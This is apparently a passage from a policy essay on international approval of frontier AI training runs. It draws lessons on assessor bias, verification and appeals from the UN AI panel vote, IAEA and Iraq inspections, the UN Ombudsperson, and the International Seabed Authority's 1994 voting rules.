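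Formal methods do not remove this judgement. Two of the reviewers used confirmation theory, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. They valued the exercise for making them examine the evidence from different angles, but found the outputs "not directly useful".

Lack of understanding could also become a ground for refusal. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that knowing we cannot understand highly advanced AI may itself be useful. A cautious assessor could reasonably refuse a run because nobody understood what it would produce, but a hostile assessor could give the same reason for refusing every application from a rival, at least until the science improves.

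An approval body could narrow this discretion by fixing its definitions, tests and pass marks before it reviewed any application. It could also require an assessor who raises a doubt to specify what evidence would settle it. Both rules would make it easier to see when assessors treated similar applicants differently. But a developer that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them, and assessors who can raise only listed doubts may overlook a hazard that nobody listed.

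An approval system can use a computation threshold to determine who must apply and a safety case to determine whether they are approved. This would keep politics out of deciding who must apply, but approval would still depend on who the assessors were.

### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

In early 2026, the UN General Assembly tried to appoint AI experts whom everyone could trust, the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel writes an annual report that summarizes existing research, but it cannot approve, refuse or inspect anything. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office. They serve for three years in a personal capacity.

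The United States asked for a vote on the list, which the Assembly might otherwise have approved without one. On 12 February, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). China, Russia, and American allies in Europe and Asia were among those in favour.

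The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and told the organization not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the United States would not cede authority over AI to "international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". Trump's and Kratsios's reported remarks at the UN do not include this reason. She also criticized the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

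The United States has therefore cited rivals' influence as one of its reasons for keeping AI away from international bodies. The remark about authoritarian regimes is closer to the fear of weaponization than anything in its 2025 AI strategy. However, she did not explain how a rival would use such influence, and she predicted the spread of "controlled surveillance societies" rather than blocked American projects. Her objection to the UN's mandate would apply even if the panel were impartial. Publishing the selection criteria and the reviewers' scores might answer her complaint about transparency, but probably not her other objections.

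Ukraine objected more narrowly that Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia, had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Associated Press describes him as a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Both descriptions may be accurate. An AI approval body would often face the same difficulty, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for companies or governments with a stake in the result.

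The vote does not show that any panel member is biased. The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts, and most of Washington's allies accepted the process. The United States also does not contest every expert appointment. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American without a vote to the Joint Inspection Unit, which independently oversees the UN system. But governments will disagree more strongly over who may stop a training run than they do over who may summarize published research.

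Britain's representative asked the new panel to agree on how it would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. An approval body could easily do the same. It could also let each side strike a few names from the pool of assessors for its case, then choose assessors by lot from the remaining names. A small pool, however, might soon run short of people who understand the newest methods.

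### Evidence from a rival's spies

An impartial assessor may still depend on biased sources. Iran has complained about this for twenty years. In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that they said came from an Iranian laptop and described work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries and objected that it could not examine the originals. The IAEA later acknowledged in its reports that the countries supplying such material had imposed restrictions that made it harder to discuss the allegations with Iran.

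An adversary's information can also be right. In September 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret atomic warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran. IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles there and at other undeclared sites. Israel had an obvious motive to accuse Iran, but the IAEA used the accusation as a reason to look and then collected its own evidence.

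An AI body could adopt the same rule, so that secret intelligence might justify a test or an inspection but never a refusal by itself. If a rival claimed that a company's previous model had hidden dangerous abilities, assessors could test that model. The rule is less useful for claims about a company's plans. An intelligence service might learn that a company meant to switch off its safeguards halfway through a run, and assessors would have nothing to test until the company did so.

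The dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s was about information flowing the other way, from inspectors to a hostile government. After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN commission searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It borrowed many of its experts from national governments and relied on American intelligence and equipment, partly because Iraq was hiding evidence. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to listen to Iraqi military communications. American officials said the eavesdropping had supported the search for weapons. Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, denied that it had spied for anyone.

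Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and many people had dismissed this as an excuse for obstruction. Iraq had deceived the inspectors, but the United States had also collected intelligence through them, a few years before it invaded the country. In December 1999 the Security Council set up a replacement commission whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Employing inspectors through the UN reduces the risk of spying, but a former intelligence officer on a UN salary may still have contacts at their old agency.

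The risk would be greater with AI than with missiles in one respect, because an inspector who copies a model's parameters has the finished product, not just the location of a factory. Even a short description of a new training method could save a competitor months of work.

### Checking a model without taking its secrets

The DeepMind reviewers' requests suggest that an honest assessor would want a lot of information. They recommended that a developer describe the whole system, including its tools and safeguards, and explain who will use it and under what supervision, what could go wrong, and why it expects the safety case to stay valid. Much of this information is sensitive, and much of it would be useful to an attacker. Developers are reluctant to share it even with customers. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not release safety cases for their general-purpose models,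 though businesses could use them to argue that their own products were safe.

An assessor can check some facts without seeing everything. The methods in the table come from Scher and Thiergart.

| What the assessor wants to know | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips a site holds | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Inspectors learn the site's layout |
| Whether a computation was what the developer declared | Repeat part of it in a data centre that both sides trust | No such data centre exists yet |
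| Whether a group of chips is joining a larger run | Restrict the data flowing in and out of the group | Inspectors need physical access |
| Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Run agreed tests inside a protected area of the chip | A well-resourced state may be able to break the protection |

The last method most directly addresses the fear of spying. A trusted execution environment is part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer loads its model, the assessor loads its tests, and neither sees the other's material. Both must also confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer will train further or release. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon, but they warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government and that most of their proposals need years of research.

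Secrecy can also make sabotage harder to detect. Barrett and colleagues point out that attacking the equipment used for assurance is itself a way to cause harm. They do not discuss rival governments, but a rival government could tamper with the tests to make a safe model look dangerous. If the developer's own staff could not inspect the tests, they might never find out why the model had failed.

A more basic problem with approval before training is that no model exists yet to put in the protected area. Assessors could test the model's predecessor, small trial versions and later the checkpoints, but for the first decision they would depend on the developer's plans and forecasts, which are hard to check without reading them. Scher and Thiergart also recommend staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no access to code and could expose a false statement in a file. However, a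 rival could recruit an employee to make up a complaint.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the nuclear agency's tools for possible use on AI. Examining them one at a time seems right, because some, such as counting and sealing equipment, have a fairly obvious counterpart in a data centre, while others do not. For example, there is not yet an equivalent for trained models of the swabs that found traces of uranium at Turquzabad, an undeclared site in Iran.

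### How the UN Ombudsperson works

Biased criteria, assessors or evidence would do less damage if an applicant could appeal to someone independent. The UN has one unusually strong example of such an appeal. The Security Council keeps a list of people and organizations linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State (ISIL), and every country must freeze their assets and bar them from travelling. A committee of the Council's 15 members manages the list by consensus, so for years any one member could block a name's removal indefinitely.

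European judges helped people on the UN Security Council's terrorism sanctions list get an independent review. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU's sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, because he had no effective way to contest the accusations. The following year the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal, and in 2011 it made the office's recommendations harder to overrule.

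Under the draft text of the current rules (United Nations, 2024), the Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from governments, and may extend this by two. He or she then has two months, which can also be extended by two, to question the petitioner and write a report. The committee gets 30 days to consider it.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays unless the committee agrees by consensus to remove it. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep them. Any member can interrupt that period by asking for the question to go to the Security Council, which then has 60 days to decide.

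A favourable recommendation thus switches the committee from consensus to reverse consensus. On the 35-seat board imagined earlier, blocking a run would then take objections from all 35 members instead of one.

The office had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024, according to *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024). Of the 102 that completed the process, 71 succeeded and 31 failed. The successful petitions removed 66 people and 28 organizations from the list. The 70 per cent success rate suggests that the office provides a real check, though it may partly reflect who applies. Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, thought that many listed people did not know they could petition.

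His method also discourages secret accusations. He considers only the information he gathers during the review and assumes nothing about what the committee may have known when it listed the person. A government that wants to keep a name on the list must therefore give him its evidence or do without it. By 2024 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified material, plus one made for a single case. He may not reveal a government's confidential information without its written consent, and the petitioner receives only an edited version of the report after the decision. The petitioner gets less than a court would offer, but more than Iran got with the laptop documents.

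Seven states sent no reply in the two cases that finished between March and September 2024. Malanjum also complained that his office lacked full autonomy within the UN, had no deputy to protect its staff if the post fell vacant, and could not plan interviews abroad because the UN was short of cash. The Council renewed the mandate for 36 months in June 2024, with Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime*, 2024). A permanent member that disliked the office could veto the next renewal.

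### Appeals by a great power in a hurry

Yassine Chekkouri's petition, one of the last to succeed before that report, reached the committee in June 2023. The Ombudsperson submitted his report ten months later and presented it in June 2024. The committee removed Chekkouri from its list that August, 14 months after the petition arrived. An AI developer that waited that long with half of its progress stopped would lose seven months, which is the entire American lead over China by Finke's estimate.

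An AI body could shorten each stage. Allowing four weeks for evidence, two for questions and two for the board would delay the same developer by about one month. But several governments failed to answer the Ombudsperson even when they had far longer, so a quick appeal would often go ahead with little evidence. A mistake would also be harder to correct, because nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it, whereas the committee can put a name back on its list.

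The referral to the Security Council is a bigger obstacle for a great power. Most governments care little whether one former suspect can open a bank account, so they have little reason to oppose a recommendation in that person's favour. China and the United States would care a great deal about each other's frontier training runs, and either could demand a referral every time. The UN's draft is also unclear about what happens if the Council deadlocks, because it keeps the sanctions in force "for that period" but also until the Council decides. If the same clause governed training runs and a deadlock meant refusal, a rival with a veto could block every run that had won its appeal.

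Removing the referral would protect the applicant, but it would give the Ombudsperson enormous power. A great power on the board would never join a consensus against its own company, so nobody could overrule a recommendation in that company's favour. The Ombudsperson could then release a dangerous run against the wishes of every other member. Few governments would accept that, and those that did would put heavy pressure on the Ombudsperson. A panel of three would be harder to intimidate, though governments would then have three appointments to fight over.

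The Council did not wait for an expert when a case became important enough. Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the coalition that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, remained on the sanctions list after becoming interim president. The United States drafted a resolution to remove him and his interior minister, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). The Council adopted it on 6 November 2025 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining, the United Nations (2025) reported. China said the text did not fully heed all members' views and forced the Council to act despite huge differences, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts resolution removing Syria transitional president from sanctions measures*.

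Removing al-Sharaa may well have been sensible, since Syria could hardly rebuild under a president whose assets every country had to freeze. But governments made the decision by vote, and China could have vetoed it. The Ombudsperson's procedure also covers only this one list. People on the Council's other sanctions lists apply through a separate office called the Focal Point, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*. Governments have given an independent reviewer this much power only over a list of terrorists whom no permanent member openly defends.

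A great power might accept a more limited appeal, in which reviewers rule only on procedure. They could check, for instance, whether assessors had applied the published definitions, shown the applicant the evidence against it and treated an earlier similar case in the same way. If the assessors had not, a new team would have to decide the case within a few weeks. Technical assessors would still judge the danger, and the appeal would not let a risky run go ahead by default. However, a careful rival could still follow every procedure and find a plausible reason to refuse.

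## Deep-sea mining licences: rules rewritten to meet the same fear

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor, combines several of the safeguards discussed so far. Experts assess each application, the voting rule favours applicants whom the experts recommend, silence can count as consent, and a special court hears complaints. Governments agreed on the present voting rules in 1994, largely to bring in the United States and other industrial countries that had rejected the original ones. This makes the Authority the closest case to a test of whether procedural safeguards can win over a wary power.

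The Authority is responsible for the seabed beyond national waters, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats as the common heritage of humankind. Companies mostly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie on the Pacific floor. A company needs a sponsoring member state and a contract with the Authority to explore, and would need another contract to mine. A Legal and Technical Commission of 41 members reviews applications, a Council of 36 states decides on them, and an Assembly of all members elects the Council (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026).

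### American objections in 1982 and 1983

In January 1982 President Reagan said that the United States would return to the treaty talks but could not accept major parts of the mining rules. His ambassador, Malone (1982), explained why to a congressional committee that February. The draft did not guarantee a contract to a qualified company with American sponsorship. Malone wanted the decision to depend only on objective standards. If a government certified that its company met them, the Authority would have to accept the certificate unless technical experts agreed that it was false or improper.

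The conference adopted the convention that April by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. Reagan announced on 9 July that he would not sign it (Reagan Library, 1982). He complained that future qualified miners had no assured access and that the decision-making process did not fairly protect American interests. He also objected to limits that would deter mining, amendments that could bind the United States without its approval, the forced transfer of private technology, and the possibility that national liberation movements would share the proceeds. In the *President's Ocean Policy Statement* (1983), he called the mining provisions contrary to the interests and principles of industrialized nations.

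American officials feared a political majority more than any single competitor. Developing countries would dominate the Assembly, where each state had one vote, and the treaty guaranteed the Soviet Union's East European group three seats on the Council. Such a majority might deny even a well-qualified American company a site, or make it wait for one.

The 1982 convention protected applicants from a hostile vote in the Council. If the commission recommended an application, the Council could refuse it only by consensus, not counting the applicant's sponsor. But an application without the commission's support needed three quarters of the Council's votes, and the Council elected the commission. Approved miners also needed a production authorization, under a ceiling linked to world demand for nickel. A hostile majority could therefore have done more harm through the commission and the production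 limits than by openly voting against an applicant.

### The 1994 Agreement, clause by clause

In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks about the industrialized countries' objections. The talks led to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which changed the mining rules without reopening the rest of the convention. Section 3 of the agreement's annex contains most of the protections against a hostile majority.

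Paragraph 15 gives four of the Council's seats to major consumers or importers of the metals, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, four to major exporters, six to developing countries with special interests, and 18 to states chosen mainly for geographical balance. One consumer seat belongs to whichever state had the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994, if it wants the seat. That state is the United States, though the clause does not name it. The 1982 text had instead reserved a seat for the largest consumer, which today would probably be China. The negotiators fixed the date so that the United States could not lose its place to a growing rival.

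Under paragraphs 5 and 9, the consumers, investors and exporters each form a voting chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a question of substance, a decision normally needs two thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four consumers could therefore block a decision that the other 33 members supported.

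Paragraph 11 protects individual applications by requiring the Council to approve any that the commission recommends, unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to refuse. If all 36 members vote, a refusal takes 24 votes, with at least three from each of the four-member chambers. Two members of the consumer chamber could therefore block a refusal even if the other 34 members voted for it. An American company would have needed only the United States and one ally in that chamber, such as Japan. China and Russia, which have both held consumer seats, could protect each other's companies in the same way, even if a project were harmful.

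Under the same paragraph, an application succeeds automatically if the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days. The Council may choose a longer period, and the period starts only after the commission has made its recommendation. If the commission recommends refusal or makes no recommendation, the applicant needs the Council's ordinary two-thirds majority and can no longer win approval by default. Under paragraph 13, the commission can decide by a simple majority of those voting, so 21 of its present 41 members could deprive a company of the Agreement's strongest protection. The members are supposed to act as independent experts, but governments nominate them. Under paragraph 12, a dispute over a refusal can go to the convention's courts.

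Other sections dealt with more of Reagan's list by removing the production ceiling, the compulsory transfer of technology, and the special review conference that could have imposed amendments. This makes the case less useful as a test of voting rules, because governments that had stayed out got better commercial terms at the same time.

### Who joined

By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the convention, almost all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The United States, Britain and West Germany had refused to sign it in 1982. Germany and Australia joined within months of the new Agreement. Italy followed in 1995; France, Japan, South Korea and China in 1996; Britain and Russia in 1997; and Canada in 2003. A United Nations treaty record lists 151 parties to the Agreement.

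The timing suggests that the rule changes mattered, but so might other developments. The Soviet Union had collapsed, many developing countries had turned towards markets, and low metal prices had made seabed mining a distant prospect. The convention was also about to take effect with or without the industrial countries. Negotiators acknowledged some of this in the Agreement's preamble (available on EUR-Lex), which refers to political and economic changes and "market-oriented approaches".

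### Applications approved, refused and delayed

The Authority's record on exploration applications looks excellent for applicants, but it has no record on applications to mine. The number of contracts below is approximate because some have ended and new ones have begun.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Exploration contracts approved | About 30 |
| Recommended applications refused by the Council | None known |
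| Notable delays | Nauru and Tonga's companies, 2008 to 2011; an Indian application put on hold in 2024; a Bahraini application still pending in March 2026 |
| Mining contracts approved | None |

The delays do not look like attacks by rivals. Nauru and Tonga themselves asked for a pause in 2009 while they worked out what they might owe if their companies caused damage. The Indian application covers an area that Sri Lanka claims as part of its own continental shelf. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* mentions the pending Bahraini application but gives no reason for the wait.

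Companies from rival powers have also won contracts. Russia holds three, and the Authority has extended one of them until 2031, according to TASS's *Russia granted exclusive right to continue ocean exploration in Pacific*. The American company Lockheed Martin obtained two through a British-sponsored subsidiary in Britain, even though the US government had no vote.

This is encouraging but not a hard test. Explorers do not sell metal, and there has been enough seabed for everyone, so governments have had little reason to obstruct one another. The Council has usually decided by consensus. The default rule may have encouraged members to agree, since they knew a refusal would probably fail, but they might have approved the same applications under a simple majority.

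Delay has instead affected the rules for mining, which the Council must adopt by consensus. One member can therefore hold up everyone's mining, even though it could do almost nothing to stop a recommended application. The 1994 negotiators foresaw part of this problem. Under section 1, paragraph 15 of the annex, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application.

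Nauru used this clause in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without rules. Governments disagreed about whether the wording forced them to approve an application or let them refuse. The Council said that mining should not begin without rules, and Nauru's company did not apply to the Authority to mine. In July 2026 the Council again failed to finish the rules, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The commission's chair blamed the missing rules for many contractors spending much less than planned.

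Many of the 46 have good environmental reasons, since scientists still know little about deep-sea ecosystems. Even so, the wait shows a limit of default approval. Members who had accepted automatic approval for exploration became much less willing to honour a default once it might have led to mining.

### Why the United States never joined

The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention that October. Treaties need the support of two thirds of senators. The Foreign Relations Committee voted in favour in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, exactly enough to block approval if all 100 voted.

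Opponents mostly objected to losing sovereignty, to paying royalties that an international body would distribute, and to possible environmental lawsuits. Some also pointed out that a reserved seat does not carry a general veto. Supporters replied that the 1994 Agreement had resolved each of Reagan's objections to the mining rules. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* sets out this argument.

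Reagan's own papers complicate that reply. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary for 29 June 1982, in which he decided not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". Yet an American report on that year's final negotiating session, also in the Reagan Library, records him saying the parts unrelated to mining were acceptable. If the diary gives his real position, he might have refused to sign even if negotiators had met every public objection. The diary is weaker evidence about the presidents after 1994, several of whom wanted to join.

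### The American licensing route since 2025

The United States had kept an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 law that lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress intended the law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. Lockheed Martin still holds two exploration licences that NOAA issued in 1984, but NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed no commercial permits in July 2026.

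On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. One of the order's stated aims is to counter China's growing influence over seabed minerals, but it does not accuse China of using the Authority to block an American company. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, had already announced that its American subsidiary would apply to NOAA. Two of the firm's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

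NOAA made the process easier in January 2026 by letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. The next day, The Metals Company's American subsidiary filed for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of this area overlaps with areas covered by the firm's contracts with the Authority.

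NOAA had issued no commercial permit by November 2026. It had certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence, and conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). NOAA also moved its decision on certifying the company's larger, combined application from the end of October to mid-December. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) describes this as a decision on the permit, but in its *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), the company expects the permit itself later, before it commissions its equipment at the end of 2027. Even NOAA, a friendly national regulator, has taken longer than the 60 days that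 the Authority's Council normally gets.

*Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that the administration awarded exploration leases in November, for which a company bid $6 million. Those leases cover American federal waters, where the Authority has no power.

### How the Authority treated an unpopular applicant

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned in March 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. That July the Council asked its commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations by supporting such plans. It also told the commission to respect due process and let the companies and their sponsors respond.

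The Nauru and Tonga companies nevertheless sued the Authority over how it was handling the inquiry. Their suits are the first contested cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international court in Hamburg. The Chamber issued interim orders on 18 July 2026 without deciding who was right. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), the orders give the first judicial guidance on how the Authority should use its discretion and treat fair procedure as part of effective regulation.

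Two days later the Council approved a five-year extension of the Nauru company's exploration contract, which was about to expire, on the commission's recommendation (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Many governments were angry with the company's parent firm, and refusing the extension would have been an obvious way to punish it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many members wanted to keep the inquiry separate and said the extension would not limit later action against the company.

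This is probably the best evidence that the safeguards work. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Authority must extend a contract if the company has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not justify mining. The commission found that the company met the criteria, and members with political reasons to refuse respected that finding. But observer groups questioned the company's good faith, and critics may reasonably think that the rules protected an applicant that was undermining the system. The inquiry could still end in a penalty.

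### Did the safeguards fail?

On one reading, the safeguards worked for most states, and the United States stayed out for unrelated reasons. Britain and West Germany had refused to sign for reasons much like Reagan's, and both later joined. In the early 1980s they, along with France, Japan and the Soviet Union, had passed seabed mining laws that prepared them to issue licences alone, yet all five still accepted the Authority's approval. In the United States, Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all supported joining. The new rules seem to have satisfied the executive branch but not the last few senators needed to approve the treaty.

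The other reading is that a state able to act alone will not accept outside approval, whatever the procedure. The United States kept its 1980 law throughout and turned to it once it considered seabed minerals important for its security. The countries that gave up their own systems did so when mining looked unprofitable, and they had less power to ignore everyone else. No safeguard in the Agreement would have given the United States as much freedom as staying out.

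The evidence fits a narrower version of the second reading better than the general claim. Independence made refusal possible but not inevitable, since American presidents asked to join for almost two decades. The United States also cannot act entirely alone. The Metals Company relies on a ship from Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, which is a member of the Authority. Legal 500 warns that companies using American permits face legal risks in other countries.

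The new voting rules seem to have removed one reason for the United States to refuse without giving it a strong enough reason to join. The Senate debated mostly sovereignty and money, and no voting chamber or deadline could settle those disputes. A country that accepted the commercial terms and objected only to the voting rules would have been a clearer test, but the 1994 negotiators changed both at once.

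### Why AI would be harder

The three-year wait for Nauru and Tonga's companies did not destroy their sites, because nodules stay where they are. A delay of that length would erase an AI developer's lead.

The stakes are also higher for AI. Mining could permanently damage large areas of seabed, but supporters of AI approval fear losses on a global scale. Leading governments expect AI to affect their military power, so they would have much more reason to obstruct rivals than the Authority's members have had over exploration. The Authority has never had to rely on default approval for a mining project, let alone for something that could harm people worldwide.

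Ownership may be the most important difference. Under the convention nobody owns the international seabed, so a miner needs someone to grant it exclusive rights to a site. Investors value those rights, and Lockheed Martin supported American membership in 2012 partly for that reason. An AI company already owns or rents its chips, and its government does not regard them as common property. An approval body would only be lifting its own prohibition, unless the treaty also offered something developers could not get alone, such as the access to advanced chips in Belfield's proposal.
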